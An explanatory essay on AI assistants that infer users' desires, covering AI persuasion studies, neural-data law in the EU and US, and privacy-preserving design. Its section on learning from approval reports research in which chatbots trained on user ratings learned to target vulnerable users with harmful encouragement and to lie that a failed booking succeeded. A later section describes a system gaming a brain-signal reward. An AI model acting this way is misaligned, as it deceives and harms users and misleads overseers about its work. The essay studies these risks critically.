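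In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of personal information in a much larger study, with 76,977 people in Britain. They gave models each person's opinion on an issue and the reasons for it, and in some versions also used details such as age and party. This moved opinions by an extra 0.43 percentage points on average, and no method of personalising the messages added more than one point. Telling the models to provide facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6.

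A wrong guess about someone can also backfire. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals for donations raised more than generic ones in one study but not in another. In both studies, appeals tailored to the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones.

These studies mostly used fixed facts about people, whereas a desire estimator would also follow their reactions from moment to moment. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to this by having 24 people in virtual-reality headsets argue with a chatbot that in some conversations secretly received their heart rate and pupil size. Before they knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness when it had the signals and 2.33 when it didn't. Across the whole study, people moved towards its position in 53% of conversations with the signals and 26% of those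 without.

The signals may not explain the difference. When the chatbot had them, it also had instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, and it asked fewer questions. It may simply have sounded more confident. A better comparison would keep the instructions but give the chatbot another person's heartbeat data.

Persuasion also requires an opportunity to raise the subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had 3,160 people use a custom-built assistant for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Their views moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for another group that had a single openly persuasive conversation.

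The subject rarely came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics, 40% of the stealth group never had a conversation that mentioned it. If those people were unaffected, the effect on the rest was about 0.034 / 0.6 = 0.057, which is still small.

This is more reassuring about politics than about shopping. Ruth may never mention basic income to her assistant, but she will ask it to find her a hotel, and that request gives it a chance to influence her choice.

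### Learning to manipulate from approval

A system can learn to manipulate people without being told to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Only 2% of these users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. It learned to encourage those users and give the others sensible advice.

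Suppose 20 of 1,000 users approve only of encouragement and the other 980 approve only of good advice. A chatbot that treats everyone alike can get at most 980 approvals, but one that can identify the 20 can get all 1,000, so training rewards it for finding them. The average quality of its advice hardly changes, which makes the problem difficult to spot. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly missed it.

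The obvious fixes worked only partly. In another setting, a chatbot whose booking tool failed learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When Williams and colleagues had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but began discouraging people from travelling. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce harmful behaviour.

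No real person took part, and the researchers wrote the simulated users to be exploitable, so the results show what this kind of training can produce but not how often it does. Evidence from real users is consistent with these results. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that Claude users rated potentially disempowering conversations favourably, though they rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated better replies. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots in commercial use, described users' ratings as unsuitable for direct training. People tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and often gave none to a clarifying question. A model trained on their ratings would therefore learn to ask Ruth less often what she wants.

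### When a brain response becomes the target

*Agent Incentives* (2021) formally describes the problem. A system has an "instrumental control incentive" over something if controlling it is a means to a higher reward. A news feed rewarded for clicks has such an incentive over a reader's opinions if they affect what she clicks. One remedy is to reward the feed for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the reader's original opinions. The feed would still gain by choosing articles she likes, but not by changing her opinions.

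The same reasoning applies to brain signals. Suppose a headset scores how pleased Ruth is. The score rises to 0.7 if her assistant books the week by the sea, and to 0.9 if it shows her pictures of puppies. If the score is the assistant's reward, it will show her the pictures. An assistant that uses the score only as information about whether she wants the holiday has no reason to show them, because they would raise the score whether or not she wanted to go, which makes the likelihood ratio 1.

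Error-related potentials have a similar weakness when used as a reward, because a robot whose mistakes nobody noticed would receive as much reward as one that made none. Existing experiments couldn't have revealed this weakness, because Kim and Santaniello and colleagues used old recordings, so neither robot had a live viewer to mislead.

Researchers can already produce a chosen brain response to some extent. In *NeuroVolve*, Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025) built a program that alters an image step by step to change the response a model predicts in a chosen brain region. They targeted the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, and started from images with a predicted response near zero. Six new people in an fMRI scanner responded more strongly to the altered images than to the originals. But ordinary photographs with high predicted responses worked just as well, and most of the altered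 images were faces with strong expressions, which advertisers already know about.

A stronger brain response also doesn't necessarily change what people do. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, used a leading model to predict viewers' brain activity during 48 popular videos, then checked whether the predictions matched the moments people replayed. The correlation was 0.06, about the same as for loudness. The model covers only the brain's surface, and deep reward regions might predict replay better. Manipulation through brain responses has not been shown to be a danger so far, but it is still a design flaw to avoid. A builder can do so fairly easily by using the signal as evidence and rewarding the system for something else.

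Deciding which desires a system should serve is harder if the system can change them. Suppose Ruth would now rate another year of late evenings at −5, but would rate it at +5 by the end of that year. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compared eight definitions of alignment for such cases. Each could either permit undesirable influence or make the system too cautious to be practical. The essay *Agency engineering* argues that even an AI aligned with human intent would reshape that intent. One reader replied that a truly aligned AI would protect people from such influence. That may be right, but a builder would still have to distinguish a truly aligned AI from one that only seems aligned.

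### The case against building mind-reading devices

Opponents of mind-reading devices argue that the technology favours people who rule without consent. Typing by thought would be about equally useful to everyone, but detecting disloyalty would be of little use to friends who enjoy working together, more useful to a company that wants to know who is about to leave, and most useful to a dictator.

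A dictatorship can suppress only so many rebels at once. Millions may hate it, but each keeps quiet until they believe others will act too. A ruler who could identify doubters one at a time could arrest them before they found each other. Opponents of building such systems imagine officials who wear a headset for ordinary office work and must regularly answer a few questions about the leader while wearing it.

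People who resist such regimes often survive by lying. Oskar Schindler saved more than 1,000 Jews from the Nazis by repeatedly deceiving and bribing officials. Others have pretended not to notice forged papers. A reliable mind-reading device would have exposed them all, along with every official who was only pretending to be loyal.

Opponents also doubt that a well-meaning company could keep the technology to itself, because the knowledge would spread through its employees, suppliers and datasets. They therefore ask people not to collect the data or build the hardware, since a boycott of the finished product would come too late.

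No existing device could do what they fear. But a dictator needs less accuracy than a court does. A dictator might accept a test that flags more honest people than liars, which a court couldn't act on, in order to remove most of the disloyal.

### Replies to the case

Some people reply that voters could use the devices on the powerful, by making candidates prove they mean what they promise. This would be valuable, but the powerful are best able to refuse. They could cite state secrets or insist on a device they controlled. Existing institutions would probably choose the questions, and might well ask about loyalty rather than honesty. Voters already catch politicians lying and often forgive them, so better detection might change little. The reply is strongest for countries where courts and elections already restrain leaders, but those countries have the least need for the devices.

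The devices could also clear innocent people and solve old crimes. This is a better reply, since wrongful convictions do great harm. But a voluntary test doesn't stay voluntary if people draw conclusions from a refusal. Suppose half of all suspects are guilty, and 70% of the guilty refuse the test but only 10% of the innocent do. A suspect who refuses is 87.5% likely to be guilty, so an innocent person who values her privacy must give it up or look guilty. A court also needs only specific facts, such as whether a man was in the shop on Tuesday. A device that could answer only such questions would be far less dangerous than one that could detect what he thinks of the government.

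Another reply is that a headset trained to recognise deliberate words may never detect hidden attitudes. Current evidence mostly supports this, because the best decoders rely on movements people are trying to make. A loyalty decoder would also face the grounding problem, because its builders would need brain recordings from people known to be disloyal. Still, these limits offer weak protection, because data collected for one purpose may serve another, as Tang and Huth's silent-film recordings did, and a prisoner might not dare to block a decoder by silently naming animals.

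Finally, the technology may be developed whatever any one company does. Some who believe this would rather see it released openly, so that people can prepare for it, than have one government develop it in secret. But even an inevitable invention can be delayed, which gives people time to agree on limits. Whether one company's restraint would delay it much is uncertain, and depends on how many others are collecting the same data.

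Most of these replies are about whether the benefits outweigh the harms. Some opponents think it is wrong to read people's thoughts by force, whoever does it and whatever the benefits, because people have nowhere else to think unobserved. None of the replies addresses this objection, though it applies to forced reading and not to a paralysed person who chooses an implant in order to speak.

### Whether a device can read a mind at all

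In *Neurorights versus Externalism about Mental Content*, Rainey (2025) questions an assumption that both sides share. According to externalism, the content of a thought depends partly on the world outside the head. Rainey adapts a thought experiment from the philosopher Hilary Putnam in which another planet is just like Earth, except that what people there call "gold" has a different chemical structure. Someone on Earth and her double on the other planet could be in the same brain state while thinking about different metals, so a brain scan wouldn't reveal which metal either of them was thinking about.

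Andy Clark and David Chalmers go further and argue that a notebook can be part of a person's mind if she relies on it as she would on memory. If Ruth keeps her holiday plans in a notebook, a headset can't scan all of them. Rainey claims only to raise enough doubt to show that devices predict mental states rather than read them, not to prove externalism.

The correction is sound, but it wouldn't protect Ruth much. The surroundings that give her thoughts their content are mostly public, so an interrogator can know most of them. If a decoder has been trained on how her brain responds when she thinks about the sea, her employer can use its predictions whether or not philosophers would call this mind reading.

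Rainey thinks the real harm is that other people may treat a prediction about someone as the truth about them. Suppose a headset wrongly indicates that Ruth is disloyal, and she says she isn't. A manager who believes the device reads her mind will take her denial as a lie. If he saw its output as a prediction that is often wrong, he would have a reason to listen to her.

A device that doesn't work can still do harm if people believe it does. If Ruth and her colleagues believe that a headset can detect disloyal thoughts, they may stop criticising the company to each other and try not to think about leaving.

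## Legal and technical limits on reading intentions

In the European Union, the AI Act probably forbids an employer from having workers wear a headset that estimates whether they mean to resign. In the United States, the legality depends on the state, and most of the laws on brain data have gaps. In both places, an employer would face fewer obstacles if it tried to learn the same thing from workers' emails.

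### The European ban at work and in schools

Article 3 of the AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's "emotions or intentions" from biometric data (data about their bodies or how they move). Article 5 bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, but doesn't mention intentions. A company selling a headset that detects whether an employee intends to resign could therefore argue that the ban doesn't apply, because the headset detects only intentions.

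The European Commission rejects that argument in its *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*. It reads the ban as covering intentions too, and limits the ban to inferences from biometric data to match the definition. It also warns against evading the ban by calling an emotion an "attitude". But the guidelines are non-binding, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* notes, so a court could still decide that the ban covers only emotions. It is also uncertain whether the ban covers desires. Wanting to leave is not an emotion, and it isn't an intention until Ruth decides to go. The Commission wants a wide reading, which would probably include desires, but neither provision mentions them.

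| What the employer's system does | Does the ban cover it, on the Commission's reading? |
|---|---|
| Infers from Ruth's voice that she is unhappy | Yes |
| Infers from EEG that she means to resign | Yes |
| Infers her mood from how she types | Yes |
| Infers her mood from what she types | No, because written text is not biometric data |
| Detects that she is tired | No, because tiredness is a physical state |
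| Infers from a customer's voice that he is impatient | No, because the ban protects staff and job applicants, not customers |

Analysing the same recording of Ruth's flat voice can therefore be legal or illegal, depending on what the system infers. It may infer that she is tired, but not that she dreads the evening. The ban could also cover an assistant that is trying to help her, because if it hears her flat "Fine, book it" at work and concludes that she is reluctant, it is inferring an emotion or intention from her voice. The Commission allows emotion recognition for an employee's own training if the results never reach the human resources department or affect her job, but a booking assistant isn't a training tool. A builder who sells to European employers should probably not use tone of voice.

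Read literally, the ban would even cover a brain implant that detects which key a paralysed employee intends to press, though the medical exception probably exempts it. The ban mostly does not cover assistants that infer goals from screenshots, because the pages someone opens are not data about their body.

Outside work and schools, the Act restricts such inferences less. It bans systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. But under the Commission's guidelines, the ban on inferring emotions doesn't stop a supermarket from using cameras to conclude that a customer is about to rob it, if the shop has safeguards and doesn't track its staff.

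The workplace ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Emotion recognition elsewhere counts as high-risk, which brings duties such as human oversight. Those duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. The law firm VdA says the transparency duties for those who use emotion recognition kept their original date. A shop that analyses its customers' emotions must already tell them, but the stricter duties do not apply until December 2027.

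### Inferred facts in European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also covers emails and clicks. Its definition of profiling includes automated processing that analyses or predicts a person's preferences, interests or performance at work, and a desire estimator fits that definition well. The strictest rules apply to special categories of data, such as data about health, religion and sexual orientation.

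In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR's extra protections for sensitive facts, such as a person's religion or sexual orientation, can apply to data that reveals those facts only indirectly. The case concerned declarations of interests that Lithuania published online, which named people's partners and so let readers infer their sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, a request for a kosher meal could count as data about religion.

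The GDPR's strictest rules protect against only some inferences. Ruth's wish for a new job belongs to no special category, so those rules wouldn't apply, but her employer would still need a legal basis for estimating it and would have to tell her about the processing. The GDPR also defines biometric data more narrowly than the AI Act does, including only data that can be used to identify a person. EEG data that only tracks Ruth's mood might not qualify, although it could count as health data.

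### Neural data laws in the United States

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. According to Antonopoulos, in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that handle neural data unfairly or deceptively. Four states had passed more specific laws by November 2025, and at least two more, Vermont and Delaware, have done so since.

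*The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025) compares the first four neural data laws. *From Maple to Mind Taps* (Cooley, 2026) describes Vermont's law, and *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act* (Future of Privacy Forum) describes Delaware's.

| State | Applies from | What it protects | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Measurements of the brain, spinal cord and other nerves | Only if someone uses them, or means to use them, to identify a person |
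| California | January 2025 | The same measurements | Leaves out anything inferred from non-neural data |
| Montana | October 2025 | Data from neurotechnology | Leaves out pupil size, movement and breathing, and may bind only companies that handle genetic data |
| Connecticut | July 2026 | Measurements of the brain and spinal cord | Leaves out other nerves |
| Delaware | January 2027 | Neural data, and inferences that reveal sensitive facts | Leaves out most data about employees |
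| Vermont | January 2028 | Neural data, as a kind of sensitive data | Only the attorney general can enforce it |

Colorado's limit may remove most of the protection, because the law covers neural data only when it is used to identify people. EEG can identify people, but headset companies mostly use it to estimate states such as focus. Montana's legislators may have created their law's limit by accident when they amended a genetic privacy law and kept its definition of a company.

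The Vermont General Assembly also passed *An act relating to neurological rights* (2026), which recognises rights to "mental and neural data privacy" and freedom of thought. For now the act is mainly a statement of principle, because it contains no definitions or penalties. An advisory council has until 15 January 2027 to propose definitions.

Few of these laws were written with employers in mind. In *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?*, Johnson (August 2026) reported that California's legislators, companies and unions were contesting how others may use data from brain sensors. Delaware's law, however, has one rule that could help Ruth. If a company sells a report on her to a prospective employer who then rejects her because of it, the employer must tell her what data it relied on, and she can ask for a person to review the decision.

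Three US senators introduced the MIND Act in September 2025. It would require the FTC to review how the law should protect data collected by neurotechnology, but wouldn't itself restrict anyone. The bill will lapse when the new Congress takes over in January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then.

### Constitutional rights and official advice

In 2021 Chile amended its constitution to require special protection for brain activity and the information that comes from it. Two years later, its Supreme Court ordered the headset company Emotiv to delete the brain data of Guido Girardi, a former senator who had bought one of its devices. The ruling shows that one person can enforce such a right against a foreign company, though it concerned recordings. The phrase "information that comes from it" might also cover conclusions drawn from a recording, but it is unlikely to cover conclusions drawn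 from someone's clicks.

UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025, which isn't binding but can influence later laws and standards. The International Brain Initiative's *EBC introduces the Seal of Responsible Neurotechnologies* describes one result, a planned seal that companies could earn by exceeding their minimum legal duties.

Lawyers disagree about whether people need new rights. Since 2017, some scholars have called for "neurorights" to protect the mind. The article *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act* reports that several international bodies now see no evident need for them, and that the Neurorights Foundation, one of their main advocates, has removed the call for new human rights from its website. Existing rights to privacy and freedom of thought may be enough in principle, but Girardi's case suggests that it matters more whether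 a court will order a company to do something specific.

The European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission, published a statement on combining neurotechnology with AI in September 2026. The statement, Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, argues that regulators should look beyond individual devices to the whole system that collects, processes and reuses brain data, including cloud services and trained models. This makes sense, because a rule for headsets does little about a model that has already learned from their recordings. ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026) lists the group's five recommendations:

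- Define and strengthen the protection of brain data, and of inferences drawn from it, in EU data protection law.
- Develop large models of brain activity responsibly.
- Protect people from disproportionate control when others use such inferences in important decisions about them.
- Build public bodies able to govern these systems.
- Check whether existing EU rules are adequate.

The BCI Pioneers Coalition's *OUR BCI* (2026) offers advice from people who have taken part in implant trials, based on a year of video discussions among them. It covers 13 areas, including informed consent, brain data privacy and care after a trial ends. The coalition wants it to lead to a binding code of practice.

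The coalition's first recommendations are about access. It wants more people to hear about trials, and it objects when doctors withhold information to avoid seeming to recommend taking part. It also wants candidates to be able to judge a trial's data practices and talk to earlier participants before they decide. The contributors chose to join trials, so they may be more favourable to implants than others with the same conditions. Still, someone who can't speak may lose more from missing a trial than from a privacy risk she understands.

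### The gap between recordings and inferences

The ethicists Marcello Ienca and Nita Farahany told Scientific American that laws on neural data are insufficient because they protect recordings but not what companies infer from them. A company could combine brain data with other digital records, infer someone's mental health or politics, and sell the conclusion. Sean Pauzauskie of the Neurorights Foundation similarly told KFF Health News that the early state laws are meant to protect the data, not to regulate any AI that might use it. The legal scholar Daniel Solove also calls the protection of neural data "insufficient" in the subtitle of *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* (2026).

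The criticism is strongest when no one has recorded the brain. Victory points out that a company could infer someone's emotional state from heart rate, breathing, sweat and speech, and might learn more from these than from the brain. California's law doesn't count that inference as neural data. Ruth's visits to the holiday site reveal more about her wish for a holiday than any current headset could, and no neural data law covers those visits.

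Legislators can't fix this just by widening the definition of neural data. The brain controls nearly everything the body does, so a broad enough definition would include every keystroke. Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* finds that some of the states' newer bills include information derived from behaviour and others exclude it.

Delaware's approach looks more promising because it depends on what a company infers. An inference that reveals a sensitive fact gets the same protection as a record of that fact, whether it came from a headset or a shopping list. Consumers also have the right to see what a company has inferred about them. But the list of sensitive facts includes national origin, health and finances, not ordinary desires, so a company could still infer that Ruth is desperate for a holiday and charge her more for it.

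### What companies allow themselves to do

In 2024 the Neurorights Foundation reviewed the data policies of 30 consumer neurotechnology companies. Nearly all had complete control over the data their users provided, so most could use it as they liked, including selling it. The foundation campaigns for stronger protection, and it reviewed what the policies allow, which may differ from what the companies do. Even so, buyers can't rely on a company's good intentions, because its next owner can do anything the policy permits.

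Ienca and his colleagues found in 2018 that most consumer devices did not send data over secure channels, and in 2025 he said he believed this hadn't changed.

### A duty to act for the user

Farahany and her colleagues proposed in July 2025 that developers of brain-computer interfaces should have a legal fiduciary duty to their users. A fiduciary must act in another person's best interests, as a lawyer must for a client. The duty would apply however the developer learned what the user wants, so it would avoid the problem of defining neural data.

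A fiduciary duty on developers would also cover harms that privacy law misses. Farahany says she now worries more about what happens on the device than about where the data goes. Her example is a Neuralink volunteer who can't speak and uses the chatbot Grok to suggest and draft his replies. The chatbot can influence what he says, and perhaps how he sees himself, without any data leaking. A developer with a fiduciary duty couldn't let a sponsor pay to shape those drafts.

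A user's best interests are hard to determine. A lawyer can usually ask her client, but a device that estimates desires might act on its estimate without asking, and its developer could defend almost any interference as good for the user. The duty would work better if it required the developer to follow the user's explicit instructions except in narrow, stated cases. The developer should also owe this duty to the wearer, even when someone else pays for the device. Otherwise, an employer who bought Ruth's headset could claim to be the client.

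### Design choices

The law mostly limits what a company may do with data it already has. The people who build a system can give stronger protection by designing it so that the company never receives the data.

| Design choice | What it protects against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Process signals on the user's device | The company, its buyers and anyone who breaks into its servers | Smaller models, shorter battery life, and faults that the developer can't see |
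| Keep only the estimated goal | Someone reusing a recording to learn other facts | Nobody can recheck the estimate |
| Delete raw signals quickly | Better decoders in the future | No data for improving the system or settling a complaint |
| Limit the goals it can infer | Conclusions that the task doesn't need | Goals missing from the list |
| Add noise | Confident conclusions about one person | Less accurate help |
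| Let users see and correct inferences | Decisions based on mistakes | Users' time, and a screen that others may read |

#### Processing on the device

The essay *Superintelligence, Superintimate* recommends decoding brain signals on the device and encrypting any raw data that leaves it. This helps only if the device belongs to the user. If Ruth's assistant runs on her work computer, her employer can get access to the data there. Local processing also doesn't stop the assistant from revealing her religion in a message to a conference organiser.

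It also does not replace ordinary security. *Hitting a NERVE with attacks on AI-powered brain-computer interfaces* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes weaknesses at every level of these devices.

#### Keeping the estimate and deleting the signal

A headset with eight sensors, each taking 250 16-bit readings a second, produces 32,000 bits every second. A choice between four goals needs only two bits. Most of the recording is probably noise, but nobody knows which parts a better decoder could use. Colorado state senator Cathy Kipp, who sponsored her state's law, asked what someone could read in five years from data collected today. Deleting recordings reduces this risk because a company can't hand them over once they are gone.

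Deletion has to cover more than the original file, because compressed descriptions of EEG can still reveal patterns in a person's brain activity, and a model may retain some information from a recording it was trained on. One compromise is to keep raw signals on the user's device for a day, so that she can dispute an estimate, and then erase them along with any compressed versions.

The estimates also accumulate. If the assistant stores an estimate of Ruth's goal once an hour, eight hours a day for 230 working days, it will have 1,840 estimates after a year. They could show that she began leaving early every Tuesday, which might mean medical treatment or job interviews. The assistant should therefore delete each estimate when it stops being useful.

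#### Limiting what the system can infer

Builders can most reliably limit which goals a system reports by giving it a fixed set of outputs. A classifier that can return only "interrupt", "wait" or "unsure" can't report that someone is pregnant. Telling a language model not to mention pregnancy is a weaker limit, because the model may still infer it and act on it. Huang and colleagues told assistants not to overshare, but the assistants still included many clues.

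The outputs need to include "unsure", for the same reason that a list of goals needs "something else". The builder should also check whether the permitted outputs reveal anything when combined, as the hourly goals did.

#### Adding noise

Randomised response, the coin-toss method for sensitive surveys, is a simple way to add noise to answers. Privacy researchers use a number, ε, to measure how strongly such methods protect privacy. In a version for yes-or-no facts, a device reports the true answer with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε) and the opposite answer otherwise. Seeing the report can raise or lower someone's odds that the true answer is yes by a factor of at most e^ε.

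At ε = 1, the device reports the truth 73% of the time, and a "yes" multiplies an observer's odds by 2.7. If the observer starts out 30% sure that Ruth wants to leave her job, one "yes" raises this to 54%. Five "yes" reports, each with fresh noise, would raise it to 98%, because the noise averages out. The device should therefore draw the noise once and repeat the same answer, or limit how many reports it sends.

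An assistant that was wrong about Ruth 27% of the time would be irritating. Noise is better suited to statistics that leave the device, such as how many users want fewer interruptions. The assistant can use the exact estimate locally and send the developer only the noisy one.

#### Seeing and correcting inferences

When a user corrects an inference, the assistant should also correct everything it based on that inference. If Ruth deletes "wants to leave her job", the assistant should also stop suggesting vacancies.

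A correction also reveals information. Someone could find it suspicious that Ruth deleted that line and left the others alone. The system should therefore hide any record of deleted inferences from other people and accept a deletion without asking for a reason. The list also shouldn't appear on a screen her manager can read.

### Inner speech and a password

Erin Kunz and colleagues tested two safeguards in their 2025 study of inner speech, the silent talking people do in their heads. The participants were four people with severe paralysis who had electrodes in the motor cortex. Existing speech implants require users to attempt to speak, which can be tiring, so the researchers tested whether imagined speech would work instead. When participants imagined sentences on request, the system decoded them in real time from a vocabulary of 125,000 words, with up to 74% accuracy.

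The researchers then looked for speech that participants hadn't meant to produce. In one task, participants counted the shapes of a certain colour on a screen, and the decoder picked up some of the numbers even though nobody had told them to count in words. In another, they memorised a sequence of arrows, and the decoder recovered part of what they seemed to be rehearsing silently. The results show that a device built for deliberate speech can pick up some private speech by accident. But these tasks encourage people to use a few predictable words, so the results don't show that an implant can follow spontaneous thought.

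For the first safeguard, the researchers labelled examples of inner speech as silence in the decoder's training data, and it learned to ignore inner speech while still decoding attempted speech well. This protects users without any effort on their part, but it does not help someone who finds attempting speech too tiring and wants to communicate by inner speech.

The second safeguard was a password. The decoder stayed locked until the user silently thought "chitty chitty bang bang", a phrase people are unlikely to think by chance. The system recognised it with over 98% accuracy. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* calls this a good example of designing for cognitive liberty, and it does let users choose when decoding starts.

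Daily use would be a harder test. Suppose the system checks for the password every second for 16 hours, or 57,600 times. If it wrongly unlocks once in 10,000 checks, it will do so about six times a day. A light or sound should therefore indicate when it is unlocked, and it should lock again after a short silence. The device also has to process brain signals continuously to detect the password, so the lock can't protect users from software that bypasses it. Someone who can force a person to wear the device might also be able to force them to think the password.

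### Questions for judging a proposed system

1. What decision will the system make, and could it simply ask the person instead?
2. What else could someone infer from the signals it records, now or with a better decoder in five years?
3. Who owns the device that processes the signals, and who can read the results?
4. What does the system keep, when does it delete it, and does deletion include compressed copies and trained models?
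5. How often is it wrong about people it wasn't trained on, and what does it do when no goal on its list fits?
6. Can the person see, correct and switch off the inferences, and can she refuse the system without anyone holding it against her?
7. Who profits if she acts on what the system suggests?
8. Does the law where she lives protect her from the inference itself, or only protect the recording?
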